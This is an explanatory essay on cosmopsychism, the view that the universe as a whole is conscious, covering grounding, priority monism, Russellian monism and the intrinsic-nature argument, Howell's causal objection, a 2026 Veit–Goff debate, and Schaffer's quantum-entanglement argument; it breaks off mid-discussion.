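# Could the universe as a whole be conscious? Cosmopsychism, intrinsic properties and parsimony

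## What it would mean for the universe to be conscious

Cosmopsychism is the view that the universe as a whole is conscious. Most of its defenders add that human and animal minds derive from this consciousness, so a person's headache would exist because of something in the universe's experience. In the philosophy of mind, cosmopsychism competes with better-known accounts of how consciousness fits into the physical world. Its current form is recent, and Nagasawa and Wager, who did much to set it out, themselves call it "highly speculative" in *Panpsychism and Priority Cosmopsychism*.

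### Consciousness and the trouble with explaining it

In this debate, "conscious" means phenomenally conscious. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone feels a toothache or hears a trumpet. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the phrase famous in 1974 by asking what it is like to be a bat. Marshall (2025), in *What is it like to be the universe?*, applies the same test to the universe, which counts as conscious if being it feels like anything at all. A thing could be conscious in this sense without thinking, wanting anything or knowing that it exists, for example if all it felt was a dim, constant ache.

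Neuroscientists know a good deal about how the brain tells colours apart or pulls a hand away from a flame. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, they have no satisfying explanation of why experience accompanies these processes. David Chalmers named this the "hard problem of consciousness". An imagined creature illustrates the difficulty. Its brain is physically identical to a human brain, and it screams and runs when someone stabs it, but it feels nothing. If this description contains no contradiction, then the physical facts alone do not settle whether there is any experience, and an explanation that uses only those facts leaves something out. Goff's *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* traces the gap to a difference in concepts, since physical science describes processes in quantities and from the outside, while people describe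 experiences by their qualities and from the point of view of whoever has them.

Many philosophers reject this reasoning. Physicalists, who hold that the facts of physical science account for consciousness, reply that the problem is a confusion, that the gap is only between two ways of thinking about the same thing, or that the science is unfinished. Dualists accept the gap and treat conscious states as non-physical. They then struggle to say what those states do, because if every physical event already has a sufficient physical cause, a non-physical pain has no role in making anyone scream. Panpsychism appeals mainly to people who find both positions unsatisfactory.

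### From the smallest things up, or from the largest down

Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is fundamental and widespread in nature. "Fundamental" means that nothing deeper accounts for it, which is how many physicists treat electric charge. Panpsychists can say that consciousness is among the basic ingredients of a rock without saying that the rock has a mind. Most of them don't think electrons have hopes or worries. They have in mind an extremely simple kind of experience, far simpler than a mouse's.

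That picture of tiny conscious ingredients is one version of panpsychism, called micropsychism, on which the fundamental conscious things are the smallest ones. It assumes what the philosopher Sam Coleman calls "smallism", the view that big things are the way they are because of the little things that make them up. Someone who drops smallism can be a cosmopsychist instead, and hold that the fundamental conscious thing is the universe as a whole. Micropsychists try to build a human mind out of a vast number of very simple experiences, whereas cosmopsychists try to find human minds within a single, enormously complex one.

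The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows cosmopsychism to be classified as a form of panpsychism, even though a cosmopsychist can deny that electrons, or even tables, are conscious in their own right. Consciousness is still fundamental on this view, and everything that exists is part of the conscious universe.

Arguments for both versions rely on a distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of how it is in itself, whatever else exists. An extrinsic property depends on the thing's relations to other things. Being two metres from the door is an extrinsic property of a kettle, because the kettle would lose it if the door were moved, even if nothing happened to the kettle. Pain looks intrinsic, since how much a tooth hurts does not seem to depend on where the door is. The distinction matters because many panpsychists are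 also Russellian monists, who think that physics describes only how matter is structured and behaves, and that hidden qualities underlying this structure also account for consciousness.

### Grounding and the priority of the whole

Philosophers usually explain what it means for one mind to "derive" from another in terms of grounding, a kind of dependence in which one fact holds in virtue of another without the second causing the first. The standard example is a party at Bill's house, which exists in virtue of the fact that Bill and his friends are dancing and drinking there. The party consists in their dancing and drinking, rather than being a further thing that they produce.

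Goff (2020), in *Cosmopsychism, Micropsychism and the Grounding Relation*, points out that a thing can be nothing over and above something else without being identical to it. Suppose Rod, Jane and Freddy are revelling at Jane's, and then Rod and Freddy go home while Ken and Clare take over. There is still a party at Jane's, but Rod, Jane and Freddy are no longer revelling. That there is a party and that those three are revelling are therefore different facts, even though the party was never anything over and above the people enjoying themselves. One model of this relation, which Goff thinks suits cosmopsychism, treats the grounded thing as an aspect of something larger. For example, a person's experience of a red patch is not their whole experience at that moment, but it adds nothing to the whole because it is already one aspect of it. Most cosmopsychists are constitutive cosmopsychists,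 who want human minds to depend on the cosmic mind in some such way.

Cosmopsychists borrow the structure of their view from priority monism, a position in metaphysics that is not specifically about minds. Schaffer (2010), in *Monism*, introduces it with a circle and its two semicircles. He asks whether the circle is built from the semicircles, or whether the semicircles are just what one gets by dividing a circle that was already there. He asks the same about the cosmos and its particles, and answers that the whole comes first. More exactly, a concrete object is basic if it depends on no other concrete object, and priority monists claim that the universe is the only basic object.

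None of this denies that tables or particles exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Monism* (2007) distinguishes priority monism from existence monism, the much stranger doctrine that only one concrete object exists. Schaffer holds that the world has parts, which are "dependent fragments of an integrated whole". Schaffer's reasons come from quantum physics and the theory of parts and wholes, and one can accept all of them and still think that the universe feels nothing.

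### Three claims in one sentence

People who say that the universe is conscious may mean quite different things by it.

The claim that the universe is conscious may mean only that the universe has some experience. Wager (2020), in *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, calls this view "simple cosmopsychism". It is compatible with the universe being derivative. If small minds combined into larger ones all the way up, the universe would be conscious, but its consciousness would depend on that of its parts. Wager sketches such "bottom-up" versions but knows of no one who defends them.

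People who say the universe is conscious may mean that it is the one fundamental conscious thing, and that any other consciousness comes from it. Philosophers usually mean this by "cosmopsychism", and it is the claim that matters for the hard problem, because a cosmic experience that was itself a by-product of smaller ones could not account for human experience.

Or they may mean that the universe thinks, and perhaps acts for reasons. Neither of the other claims implies this. Human thinking depends on complex, highly evolved brains, and the universe has no obvious counterpart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that cosmic consciousness is "a gigantic mess", too incoherent to support any thought at all. Goff held much the same view in a 2017 book, but has since developed a version of cosmopsychism in which the universe does pursue goals. This version is meant to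 address a separate puzzle, the apparent fine-tuning of the laws of physics for life. Goff still thinks that someone who only wants to explain human and animal consciousness is unlikely to need an intelligent cosmos.

Opinions differ widely about what the cosmic experience is like. The British idealist Timothy Sprigge described an eternal, all-embracing consciousness that is contented, even joyful. In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers considers whether it is something like seeing, a stream of thought, or imagining, but suspects that the truth, if there is one, resembles nothing in human life. But Marshall notes that if the universe's experience grounds human experience, the two cannot be completely unlike. Otherwise, the gap between matter and mind would reappear as a gap between two kinds of experience.

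### Pantheism and idealism

Pantheism, the view that the universe is God, overlaps with cosmopsychism. The sixteenth-century philosopher Francesco Patrizi, whose term "panpsychia" gave panpsychism its name, used it for the presence of God's mind throughout the cosmos. Nagasawa, in *Panpsychism versus Pantheism, Polytheism, and Cosmopsychism*, argues that if anything divine must have experiences, then a divine universe is conscious, but a conscious universe need not be divine. A universe with disordered experience, for example, would be a poor object of worship. Nagasawa also distinguishes cosmopsychism from the Gaia hypothesis, which concerns life, not consciousness, and only one planet.

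Idealism is harder to separate from cosmopsychism. Chalmers defines it as the thesis that mental facts ground all concrete facts, and "cosmic idealism" as the version in which those mental facts concern a single cosmic mind. On this view, stars and stones can still be real and exist when nobody observes them, but their underlying nature is mental. Every cosmic idealist is therefore a cosmopsychist, but a cosmopsychist who thinks that human minds are also fundamental is not a cosmic idealist, though they may still be an idealist of a mixed kind. To avoid idealism altogether, a cosmopsychist has to accept that something nonmental is fundamental. This might be a biological or moral feature of the world that does not come from the cosmic mind, but the most important option in practice is to give the universe itself fundamental properties that are not mental. Goff has done this, proposing that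 the universe's consciousness is joined to something else that nobody can currently conceive of.

### Constitutive and non-constitutive forms

In constitutive cosmopsychism, facts about the conscious universe ground all other facts, including what each person is feeling. A human mind exists because of the cosmic mind in roughly the way a party exists because people are revelling. This is the economical version of cosmopsychism, since it has one fundamental thing and needs nothing extra to produce the rest. It is also demanding, because its defenders have to show how the universe's experience could be enough, by itself, for yours to exist.

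Non-constitutive cosmopsychists treat human and animal minds as fundamental in their own right, even if the conscious universe causes them to exist. In the "emergent" form, laws of nature ensure that new minds arise when part of the universe reaches the right condition, much as a dualist might posit laws that link brains to minds. Chalmers also lists an "autonomous" form, in which human minds do not wholly depend on the cosmic one. Both forms add to the list of fundamental things, and Goff accepts that a non-constitutive cosmopsychist may not count as a priority monist.

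Philosophers do not always fit this scheme. Wager places Goff's earlier work in the constitutive camp, but Goff has since defended a hybrid view in which new subjects of experience emerge by law and take over experiential qualities that the universe already had. Wager finds Freya Mathews hard to place on either side. He reads Ludwig Jaskolla and Alexander Buck as holding that the conscious cosmos is the only thing that exists. If that reading is right, they fall outside the division, because there are no other minds for the cosmos to ground or cause.

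### Ancestry and recent defenders

The idea is much older than the word "cosmopsychism". In the *Timaeus* Plato describes the world as a living creature with a soul and reason, and the Stoics later identified that world soul with the universe itself. Marshall warns against reading too much into this, since Plato had no vocabulary of "consciousness" and was writing about soul as a thinking source of motion. Shani observes in *Cosmopsychism and Non-Śankaran Traditions of Hindu Non-dualism* that cosmic consciousness has been a staple of Hindu philosophy since the Upanishads. The nearest modern ancestors are the German Gustav Fechner (1801–1887) and the American Josiah Royce (1855–1916), who both took a world-soul or world-mind to be the foundation of reality and ascribed no minds to the smallest bits of matter. Interest in any kind of panpsychism then faded for most of the twentieth century,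 with Sprigge a rare exception.

Marshall credits Justin Gaudry with introducing the term "cosmopsychism" in 2008. The view's main recent defenders, several using their own labels, are Mathews in 2011 ("cosmological panpsychism"), Jaskolla and Buck in 2012 ("panexperiential holism"), Itay Shani in 2015, Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager in 2016 ("priority cosmopsychism") and Philip Goff in 2017. Wager (2025) makes a book-length case for the view in *In Defence of Cosmopsychism*.

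Much of this activity arose because micropsychists have great trouble explaining how many small minds could add up to one large one. In *Beyond Combination*, Shani and Keppler (2018) name the hope of doing better by starting with the whole universe as a major reason for the new interest. Whether that hope is justified depends on what a conscious universe would explain that would otherwise go unexplained, whether about human experience or about what physical things are in themselves, and on what it would leave unexplained. Goff concedes that the move has so far only "pushed the lump to another part of the carpet". A conscious universe, taken by itself, accounts for one subject, which leaves billions of conscious people to be explained.

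## The argument that physical things must have intrinsic qualities

Physicists can state with great precision how an electron behaves. According to a long line of philosophers, they cannot state what an electron is, apart from how it behaves. Panpsychists and cosmopsychists propose that experience is the missing part. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Physics describes only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged in space and time and how the arrangement changes.
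2. Structure cannot exist on its own. Something has to have it.
3. So physical things have non-structural properties that underlie their structure. Philosophers call these properties quiddities.
4. Experience is the only quality that anyone knows from the inside.
5. So experience is a candidate for what the quiddities are.

The opening claim is called structuralism about physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* explains that Russellian monists also use the quiddities to account for consciousness, hoping to solve two problems. The quiddities would give physical structure a foundation, and because they would also make up consciousness, feelings would have the role in physical causation that dualists struggle to give them.

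### Where the argument comes from

Leibniz developed an early version of this argument around 1700. He was responding to Descartes, who had held that matter is essentially whatever extends in three dimensions. Leibniz argued that to be extended is to have many parts that exist side by side, which is a relation among those parts. Each part is extended only because of relations among its own parts, and so on without end. Leibniz thought that nothing real could consist of relations alone, and he held that mind-like substances underlie matter. Kant agreed that people find "nothing but relations" in matter, but denied that anyone could know much about what lies beneath these relations.

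Bertrand Russell revived the idea in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), where he wrote that physics aims to discover the "causal skeleton of the world". Stoljar explains the image in *Four Kinds of Russellian Monism*, writing that "the beast of nature may have flesh as well as bones", but that physicists are not concerned with the flesh.

A year later the astronomer Arthur Eddington added the step about experience. Physicists, he wrote, know atoms only through "pointer readings", meaning what their instruments register. The one exception he could think of was his own brain. Instruments would give readings for it too, but he could also tell that a "background of consciousness" lay behind them. He guessed that whatever lies behind the other readings is continuous with this consciousness. Chalmers put the argument into its current form in 1996 and introduced the name "Russellian monism" in 1997.

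### What charge comes down to

Chalmers's version of the argument relies on a regress. An electron, for example, has negative charge. A physicist would explain negative charge by what it does, which is to repel other negative charges and attract positive ones. Coulomb's law gives the size of the force as F = kq₁q₂/r², where q₁ and q₂ are the two charges, r is the distance between them and k is a constant. So to explain what charge is, we also have to explain what force is.

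According to Newton's F = ma, force is what makes a mass accelerate. Mass is how strongly a thing resists acceleration when a force acts on it, so force and mass are each defined in terms of the other. Of the three quantities, only acceleration isn't a tendency to do something, and it is a change in how fast a thing's position is changing. Combining F = ma with Coulomb's law gives a = kq₁q₂/mr², which reduces charge to a rule about how quickly things accelerate towards or away from each other.

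Chalmers writes that physicists characterise each entity by its relations to others "and so on forever". In this example, though, part of the chain runs in a circle and the rest stops at distances and times. This supports the argument just as well, because the descriptions include no feature of the electron other than its relations and its tendencies to enter into them.

This circle is one of definitions, and it may show only how physicists identify charge. David Lewis held that the terms of a scientific theory get their meanings together, from their roles in the theory as a whole. On this account, some circularity is normal and harmless. Stoljar notes that some philosophers similarly argue that although the word "solid" describes a tendency, solidity itself need not be one.

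To draw a conclusion about electrons from definitions, the argument needs a principle about the world, that a thing can have a tendency only because of something else about it. Stoljar's example is a chair that is uncomfortable because of, say, its shape. By analogy, a solid object must have some further property that makes it solid. This can't be its size, shape or position, since an empty region of space can have those too. Schroer, in *Is There More Than One Categorical Property?*, considers a related argument, that objects need "categorical" properties (ones that aren't mere tendencies) to differ from empty space.

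The everyday examples give the principle only limited support. A chair is uncomfortable because of its shape, and a ball rolls because it is round, but shape is itself structural, so in both cases further structure explains the tendency. Judging from these examples, we would expect charge, too, to depend on a hidden arrangement of something. If an electron has no parts, then either its charge is a tendency with nothing underlying it, or what underlies it is unlike anything in the examples.

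### Shape, and two ways of being intrinsic

Shape also poses a problem for the opening claim, which panpsychists often express by saying that physics describes only extrinsic properties. A ball is round whatever else exists, so roundness is intrinsic, and physicists describe shapes all the time.

Derk Pereboom's answer, which draws on Leibniz and Kant, separates two kinds of intrinsic property. It uses the notion of grounding, on the understanding that whatever grounds a property also guarantees it. The definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia gives them, come to this:

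- P is a **relatively intrinsic** property of X if and only if P is intrinsic to X and extrinsic properties of X, or of X's parts, ground P.
- P is an **absolutely intrinsic** property of X if and only if P is intrinsic to X and no extrinsic properties of X, or of X's parts, ground P.

A ball is round because every point on its surface is the same distance from its centre. Being that far from the centre is an extrinsic property of each point. These extrinsic properties ground the roundness of the whole ball, so its roundness is only relatively intrinsic. Structuralists about physics can then say that physics describes extrinsic and relatively intrinsic properties but no absolutely intrinsic ones, and Russellian monists can say that quiddities are absolutely intrinsic.

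The definitions work for the ball, but they are harder to apply to the most basic physical things, which are the argument's main concern. Alter and Pereboom (2021), in *Russellian Monism and Structuralism About Physics*, use a slightly different wording, in which the grounding properties must be extrinsic properties of X's *parts* and must ground P fully. Suppose that an electron has no parts other than itself, and that its mass is intrinsic. If "parts" excludes the thing itself, then on this wording the electron's mass is automatically absolutely intrinsic, and physicists describe an absolutely intrinsic property whenever they state it. The encyclopedia's wording avoids this result by allowing the electron's own extrinsic properties to ground its mass. But it is hard to see how the electron could have its mass whatever else exists, and also have it in virtue of its relations to other things.

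Chalmers proposes a definition that may work better, on which a property is structural if we can characterise it fully using concepts of logic, mathematics and natural law, and perhaps of space and time. Mass then counts as structural if the equations describe it completely, whether or not the electron has parts. Stoljar doubts that any of these proposals distinguishes structural properties from others in the way Russellian monists need, and the encyclopedia treats the matter as open.

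### Whether physics describes only structure

Stoljar points out that Russell based his view that physics is limited to structure on a theory of perception, not on an examination of physics. Russell thought that people are directly aware only of certain qualities, and that when they infer anything about the outside world from these, "it is only structure that we can validly infer". Many philosophers now reject the first claim. Stoljar adds that the second doesn't follow from it, since it is unclear why people couldn't form hypotheses about something other than structure.

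In "A Physicalist Critique of Russellian Monism" (2015), Alyssa Ney considers four readings of the claim. It could be about what physicists' words mean, what physicists can know, what their theories say exists, or what an ideal theory ought to say exists. She concludes that none of these readings gives a good reason to add anything to physics. Against the reading about meaning, she objects that physicists do more than list the causes and effects of mass. They also say what kind of mathematical object represents it, a single positive number with no direction, and charge needs a different kind. So, according to Ney, physicists partly describe what mass and charge are like in themselves.

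Alter and Pereboom reply that this is still structure, because a description in terms of positive numbers is mathematical and therefore structural by Chalmers's definition, even if it isn't relational. That seems right, and it suggests that the claim survives Ney's example if "structural" replaces "relational". But the change also makes the claim easier to satisfy, since physicists write their theories in mathematics. If everything they can write in mathematics counts as structure, it is unsurprising that they describe only structure.

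Alter and Pereboom also reply, more boldly, that Russellian monists don't need structuralism about physics. They need only say that *some* of what physics describes is structural, that quiddities underlie it, and that quiddities make up consciousness. All of this could still be true if physicists one day described the quiddities too.

This works as a defence of Russellian monism, but it gives less support to the argument at the start of this section. Steps 2 and 3 don't need structuralism, because if any structure exists and structure needs a non-structural bearer, there are quiddities, whether or not physics describes them. But step 4 does depend on structuralism, because if physicists could describe quiddities, experience would no longer be the only quality available to fill the gap. Alter and Pereboom accept that the argument from solving two problems at once requires physics to have "a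 quiddity-shaped hole". They also raise the possibility that something other than quiddities explains structure, but set it aside as a significant concern for another occasion.

### Whether structure needs anything underneath

Some philosophers accept that physics describes only structure and add that there is nothing else to describe. James Ladyman and Don Ross defend such a view in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). If they are right, it is a mistake to look for something that has the structure, and our habit of picturing the world as a collection of little objects encourages that mistake.

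Chalmers calls such views respectable, but objects that they "seem to yield a world devoid of substance or qualities". A structuralist could agree with much of that description and ask what is wrong with it. The usual answer is the principle that a thing's tendencies must be based on something about the thing. A glass, for example, can't be fragile unless something about it makes it so.

Hiddleston (2017), in *Dispositional and categorical properties, and Russellian Monism*, thinks that this answer counts one property twice. The property of having a mass of 1 gram, for example, has features of its own. It is a smaller mass than 2 grams, and anything that has it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared under a force of 0.001 newtons. Features like these make up the property's role. When a Russellian monist asks what plays the role, Hiddleston answers that the property of having a mass of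 1 gram does, so there is no need for a second, hidden property behind it. He suggests that almost everything of scientific interest is both a tendency and the thing behind the tendency, and that purely dispositional and purely categorical properties are the ends of a spectrum.

Some panpsychists would accept the identity. Galen Strawson holds in *The identity of the categorical and the dispositional* that there is no real distinction between a thing's categorical properties and its powers. Alter and Pereboom likewise reply to Hiddleston that on leading versions of Russellian monism, mass and charge are the quiddities, and physicists describe what these properties dispose things to do. This does not seem to answer Hiddleston's main complaint. If the property that physicists describe and the supposedly hidden property are the same, someone still has to explain why physicists know only one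 side of it. The explanation would have to be structuralism about physics, which Alter and Pereboom prefer not to rely on.

The principle itself also has a problem, which Howell (2014) brings out in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*. Suppose some quality underlies negative charge but would have underlain something else if the laws had been different. Then something about the quality, as things actually are, should make it underlie charge. If something does, we can ask the same question about that feature. If nothing does, the link between the quality and charge is a brute fact. But someone who accepts brute facts of this kind might as well accept it as a brute fact that electrons repel each other, without positing any quality underneath.

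A Russellian monist can avoid this by saying that the quality couldn't have underlain anything else. Otherwise, quiddities seem to move the unexplained tendency to a more basic level, where it isn't obviously less mysterious.

Consciousness probably provides the best reason to think that structure isn't everything. Chalmers argues that one can deduce only truths about structure from other truths about structure, and that truths about consciousness are not truths about structure. If he is right, there is more than structure wherever there is a conscious brain, and Ladyman and Ross are wrong. But this reasoning won't persuade a physicalist who thinks that a pain might consist in structure. It also makes the part of the argument about electrons and charge much less important, since anyone who accepts it believes in something non-structural before considering what physics leaves out.

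### Whether quiddities would do any causal work

Russellian monists hope that feelings can cause things by being the qualities that underlie physical causes. Howell's main objection is that feelings would still cause nothing.

Howell asks the reader to imagine a world in which the feeling of redness underlies negative charge. Redness here is only a stand-in for whatever quality electrons might have. In a second world, the feeling of greenness underlies negative charge, and redness underlies the powers associated with spin. Redness feels the same in both worlds but has different effects. In a third world, either feeling can underlie negative charge, so the two have the same effects although they feel different. In these cases, how a quality feels can vary independently of what it causes. Howell then argues that every physical event already has a sufficient cause in whatever gives the quality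 its causal role. How the quality feels contributes nothing further, much as the redness of a brick does not help it to break a window.

Howell argues that if the most basic feelings have no causal effect, then neither do the human feelings they make up, unless new causal powers appear at the level of brains. In that case, Russellian monists would face the dualist's old problem again. Howell is discussing tiny things, but the same reasoning seems to apply if the underlying quality belongs to the universe.

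Alter and Coleman (2019), in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, reply that the argument depends on what it means to call these worlds possible. If it means only that they involve no contradiction, nothing follows about causes in the actual world. Striking a match can cause a fire even though it would do nothing under different laws of nature. If it means that the worlds are possible given the actual laws of nature, Alter and Coleman say Russellian monists should deny it, because on Russellian monism those laws include ones about which quality underlies which tendency. For example, if redness underlies negative charge by law, a world in which greenness underlies it breaks that law.

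This reply seems to show that Russellian monism is consistent with feelings having effects, since redness can cause something even if greenness could have caused it instead. But the reply requires extra laws that no experiment could detect, because every measurement would come out the same if greenness took over the entire role of redness. Howell would presumably still ask whether redness has its effects *because* of how it feels.

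A Russellian monist might instead say that the feeling and its effects can't be separated in any possible world. Howell accepts that this "might in fact dodge" the objection, but thinks it removes the reason for being a Russellian monist. Most people come to the view because they can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person that feels nothing. But they can also conceive of the feeling of redness without any tendency to repel electrons. If conceiving of a separation shows that it is possible in the first case, it should also do so in the second. Alter and Coleman reply that Howell misunderstands what Russellian monists have to accept.

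None of this bears directly on whether quiddities exist. If Howell is right, they may exist and even be feelings, but one of the two problems they were meant to solve remains unsolved.

### Veit and Goff in 2026

A recent exchange shows how far apart the two sides still are. In February 2026 the philosopher Walter Veit published a reply to Goff, "Will Science Ever Explain Consciousness?" Goff answered in the comments, and the two went back and forth for five days. Veit (2026) published the exchange separately on 2 December as *My Debate With Philip Goff*, and wrote that he didn't think there was a real winner.

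Veit put a dilemma to Goff about intrinsic natures. If scientists never explain what things are in themselves, then they haven't fully explained anything, and consciousness is no special problem for them. If they sometimes do explain this, there is no reason to assume that they can't do it for consciousness.

Goff seems committed to the first option. In LSE's *Do Electrons Dream of Electric Sheep?*, he defends what he calls the "austerity thesis", that we learn from physical science what matter does and "absolutely nothing" about its intrinsic nature. So he would agree that the gap is everywhere. He thinks consciousness is special because people know something about it by another route. That is why, when Veit raised the dilemma, Goff kept asking whether a neuroscientist blind from birth could learn from her science what it is like to see red.

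Veit answered that the neuroscientist could learn something about colour experience. He gave the example of Donald Griffin and other bat researchers, who he thinks understand what it is like to be a bat much better than most people do. Goff agreed that the neuroscientist could learn a great deal about the "quantitative structure" of colour experience, but asked whether she would know its qualitative character.

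Veit's examples don't quite answer Goff's question. A bat researcher may know which differences a bat can detect and how fast, but this is the structural kind of knowledge that Goff grants. However, many physicalists accept that the blind neuroscientist is missing something, but think she lacks a way of thinking about a physical fact she already knows. To conclude from her ignorance that physics leaves out a property, Goff needs the further claim that having an experience reveals part of what the experience is.

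As part of his broader case, Veit (2026) argues in *Is Consciousness Everywhere* that nobody should have expected scientists to solve consciousness in fifty years, when they do not yet fully understand a single neuron. This is a fair answer to anyone impatient with neuroscience, but a weaker one to the intrinsic nature argument, which holds that another fifty years of work would produce only better descriptions of structure.

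### From quiddities to experience

Even if the argument succeeds as far as step 3 and there are quiddities, they might be of no use to a panpsychist. David Lewis believed in quiddities, but on his view two of them could play exactly the same role in nature and differ only in being two properties rather than one. Stoljar points out that this kind of difference can't matter to consciousness: "If F is implicated in our suffering, so too is F*." A panpsychist needs quiddities with some character of their own, and the claim that structure must belong to something doesn't obviously show that there are any. Schroer suggests that the arguments about categorical properties may support only a single such property. If there were only one quality, the same everywhere, a panpsychist would have to rely heavily on structure to explain why a toothache differs from the sound of a trumpet.

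Experience may also not be the right sort of thing to be a quiddity. Pain looks intrinsic, but so does the roundness of a ball, and roundness is only relatively intrinsic. Pain might likewise belong to a person whatever happens outside them, yet be grounded in relations among their neurons. Introspection may not settle this. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the comparison of a taste that seems simple to the taster but is a blend of sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami. So step 4 needs a separate argument that no arrangement of neurons could be enough for pain.

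Even if experience qualifies, there are other candidates. Pereboom finds several nonmental ones in the history of philosophy. Aristotelians believed in a "prime matter" that takes on form, and Locke thought of solidity as whatever in a body keeps other bodies out. Some contemporary philosophers propose causal powers that underlie tendencies without being reducible to them. Chalmers describes "protophenomenal" properties, which involve no experience individually but constitute it in the right combination. A dualist could also consistently hold that quiddities exist and have nothing to do with consciousness.

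Panpsychists object that the physical candidates don't help with the hard problem. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who learns every physical fact about colour while living in a black-and-white room. She could apparently learn all about causal powers there and still not know what red looks like. But this reason for wanting a different kind of quiddity comes from the problem of consciousness. The argument about charge and force doesn't require whatever underlies them to also explain how red looks.

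Unknown quiddities may even help the physicalist. Stoljar imagines someone looking at an enormous box of fruit, with evidence only that it contains citrus fruit. This person can't conceive of a box exactly like it but without apples, even if they claim to, because they don't know what else is in the box. Similarly, someone who imagines an unconscious duplicate of a human being may be imagining a duplicate of only the structure, and may not know whether a duplicate that included the quiddities would be conscious. A physicalist who counts quiddities as physical can then resist the thought experiment that leads many people to reject physicalism.

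Experience is the only quality anyone knows from the inside. This fact about human knowledge makes experience easy to think of as a quiddity, but doesn't by itself make it likely to be one. Eddington expected the background of other pointer readings to be continuous with his own consciousness, but did not suppose that it always had "the more specialized attributes of consciousness". Goff tries to supply the missing support by arguing that the simplest available hypothesis is that experience is everywhere. The five steps also don't settle whether the qualities belong to countless particles or to a single thing, the universe. If they belong to the universe, the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties needs to be reexamined.

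## Why the bearer of those qualities might be the universe as a whole

Suppose that quiddities exist and that some of them are experiential. Most panpsychists would look for them in electrons and quarks, but a cosmopsychist can reason differently:

1. Quiddities are fundamental properties.
2. Fundamental properties belong to fundamental objects.
3. The universe is the only fundamental object.
4. So the quiddities belong to the universe.

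The first premise is close to a definition, because quiddities are supposed to underlie whatever physicists describe. The second is plausible, and Schaffer accepts something like it. According to Calosi's *Quantum monism* (2018), Schaffer wants to keep a "plausible connection between being a fundamental object and bearing fundamental properties". Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise, which is priority monism. Schaffer's 2010 arguments for it come from physics and the theory of parts and wholes, and none relies on a claim about consciousness.

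### Ways of cutting the universe

Schaffer compares the universe to a pie. Whether the pie is left whole, halved or cut into crumbs, the pieces make up all of it and none overlap. He argues that the basic objects must make up the universe in the same way.

The basic objects must together cover everything, because they and their basic relations should be enough to fix all the rest. If they left out a cabinet, nothing would settle what the cabinet was like. They also must not overlap, because basic things should be able to vary independently. Two overlapping red circles can't, because if one turned green all over while the other stayed red all over, the region they share would have to be both colours.

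Schaffer calls this the "tiling constraint". Everything else is part of the universe and so overlaps it, which means that the universe and something smaller can't both be basic. Pluralists hold that there are at least two basic objects, all of them smaller than the universe. To refute them, Schaffer only has to show that the universe is basic.

Someone could reject the constraint and allow basic things to overlap. Schaffer accepts that both the universe and some of its parts could then count as basic. He also assumes that chains of dependence end and never run in a circle. He calls these assumptions weighty and doesn't try to defend them fully.

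An old objection to monism is that a single basic thing could not account for a varied world. Schaffer replies that one thing can have a varied property. A tablecloth can be polka-dotted, for example, and the differences between its dots and its background follow from the pattern of the whole. Cosmopsychists can say the same about the variety in the universe's experience.

### Two entangled particles

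Schaffer's main argument is about entanglement. When an experimenter measures an electron's spin along some direction, there are only two possible results, up and down, which we can write as 0 and 1. Two electrons, A and B, can share a state called the singlet:

(|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2

In each bracket, the first digit is A's result and the second is B's. The probability of each pair of results is the square of the size of the number in front of its bracket, here (1/√2)² = ½. So there is a 50% chance that A is up and B is down, a 50% chance of the reverse, and no chance that they match.

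To describe B alone, physicists "trace out" A. Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *Nonlocal action in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, carry out the calculation for this state. Written out in full, the pair's state has four terms:

½(|01⟩⟨01| − |01⟩⟨10| − |10⟩⟨01| + |10⟩⟨10|)

Tracing out A means keeping the terms in which A's digit is the same on both sides, then deleting that digit. The two middle terms disappear, which leaves ½|1⟩⟨1| + ½|0⟩⟨0|. Physicists call this state "maximally mixed". Whichever direction an experimenter measures along, B has an even chance of being up or down, and so does A.

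Entropy measures how much a state leaves undetermined. Its formula is S = −Σ p log₂ p, where the p's are the probabilities in the mixture. The pair is in one definite state with probability 1, so its entropy is 0 bits. Each electron has two possibilities, each with probability ½, so its entropy is ½ + ½ = 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued system. Ordinary objects don't behave like this, since anyone who knows exactly which two cards are on the table, and where, knows what each card is.

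The minus sign in the singlet appeared only in the terms that vanished. Changing it to a plus gives a different pair whose electrons are in the same individual states. An experimenter can detect the difference by measuring both spins horizontally as well as vertically. Two uncorrelated electrons, each maximally mixed, form a third pair with the same individual states.

| Pair | Entropy of the pair | Entropy of each electron | Both measured vertically | Both measured horizontally |
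|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlet (minus sign) | 0 bits | 1 bit | Always opposite | Always opposite |
| Plus sign instead | 0 bits | 1 bit | Always opposite | Always the same |
| Unrelated electrons | 2 bits | 1 bit | No connection | No connection |

Someone who knows the state of each electron and the distance between them still can't tell which row is right, but someone who knows the state of the pair can work out the state of each electron. *Atomism versus Holism in Science and Philosophy* (2009) presents this as a reversal of David Lewis's "Humean supervenience", the doctrine that local qualities and their arrangement in space and time fix everything else. Schaffer concludes that an entangled system is a fundamental whole and that its parts depend on it.

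Pluralists can reply that entanglement is itself a basic relation between electrons, so the electrons and their relations do settle which row is right. Schaffer objects that in quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics with relativity, there may be no definite number of particles. An accelerating observer can detect many particles where an observer moving steadily detects none, so particles seem poor candidates for basic objects. He also objects that physicists treat the total spin of a silver atom just as they treat the spin of an electron. If the atom's spin were a relation among its parts, it would be a different kind of property from the electron's.

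The objection from field theory counts against treating particles as basic, but not so clearly against pluralism, since a pluralist could take regions of space as basic and say that they are entangled. The objection about silver atoms shows that the pluralist's account is less tidy, though this drawback may be acceptable.

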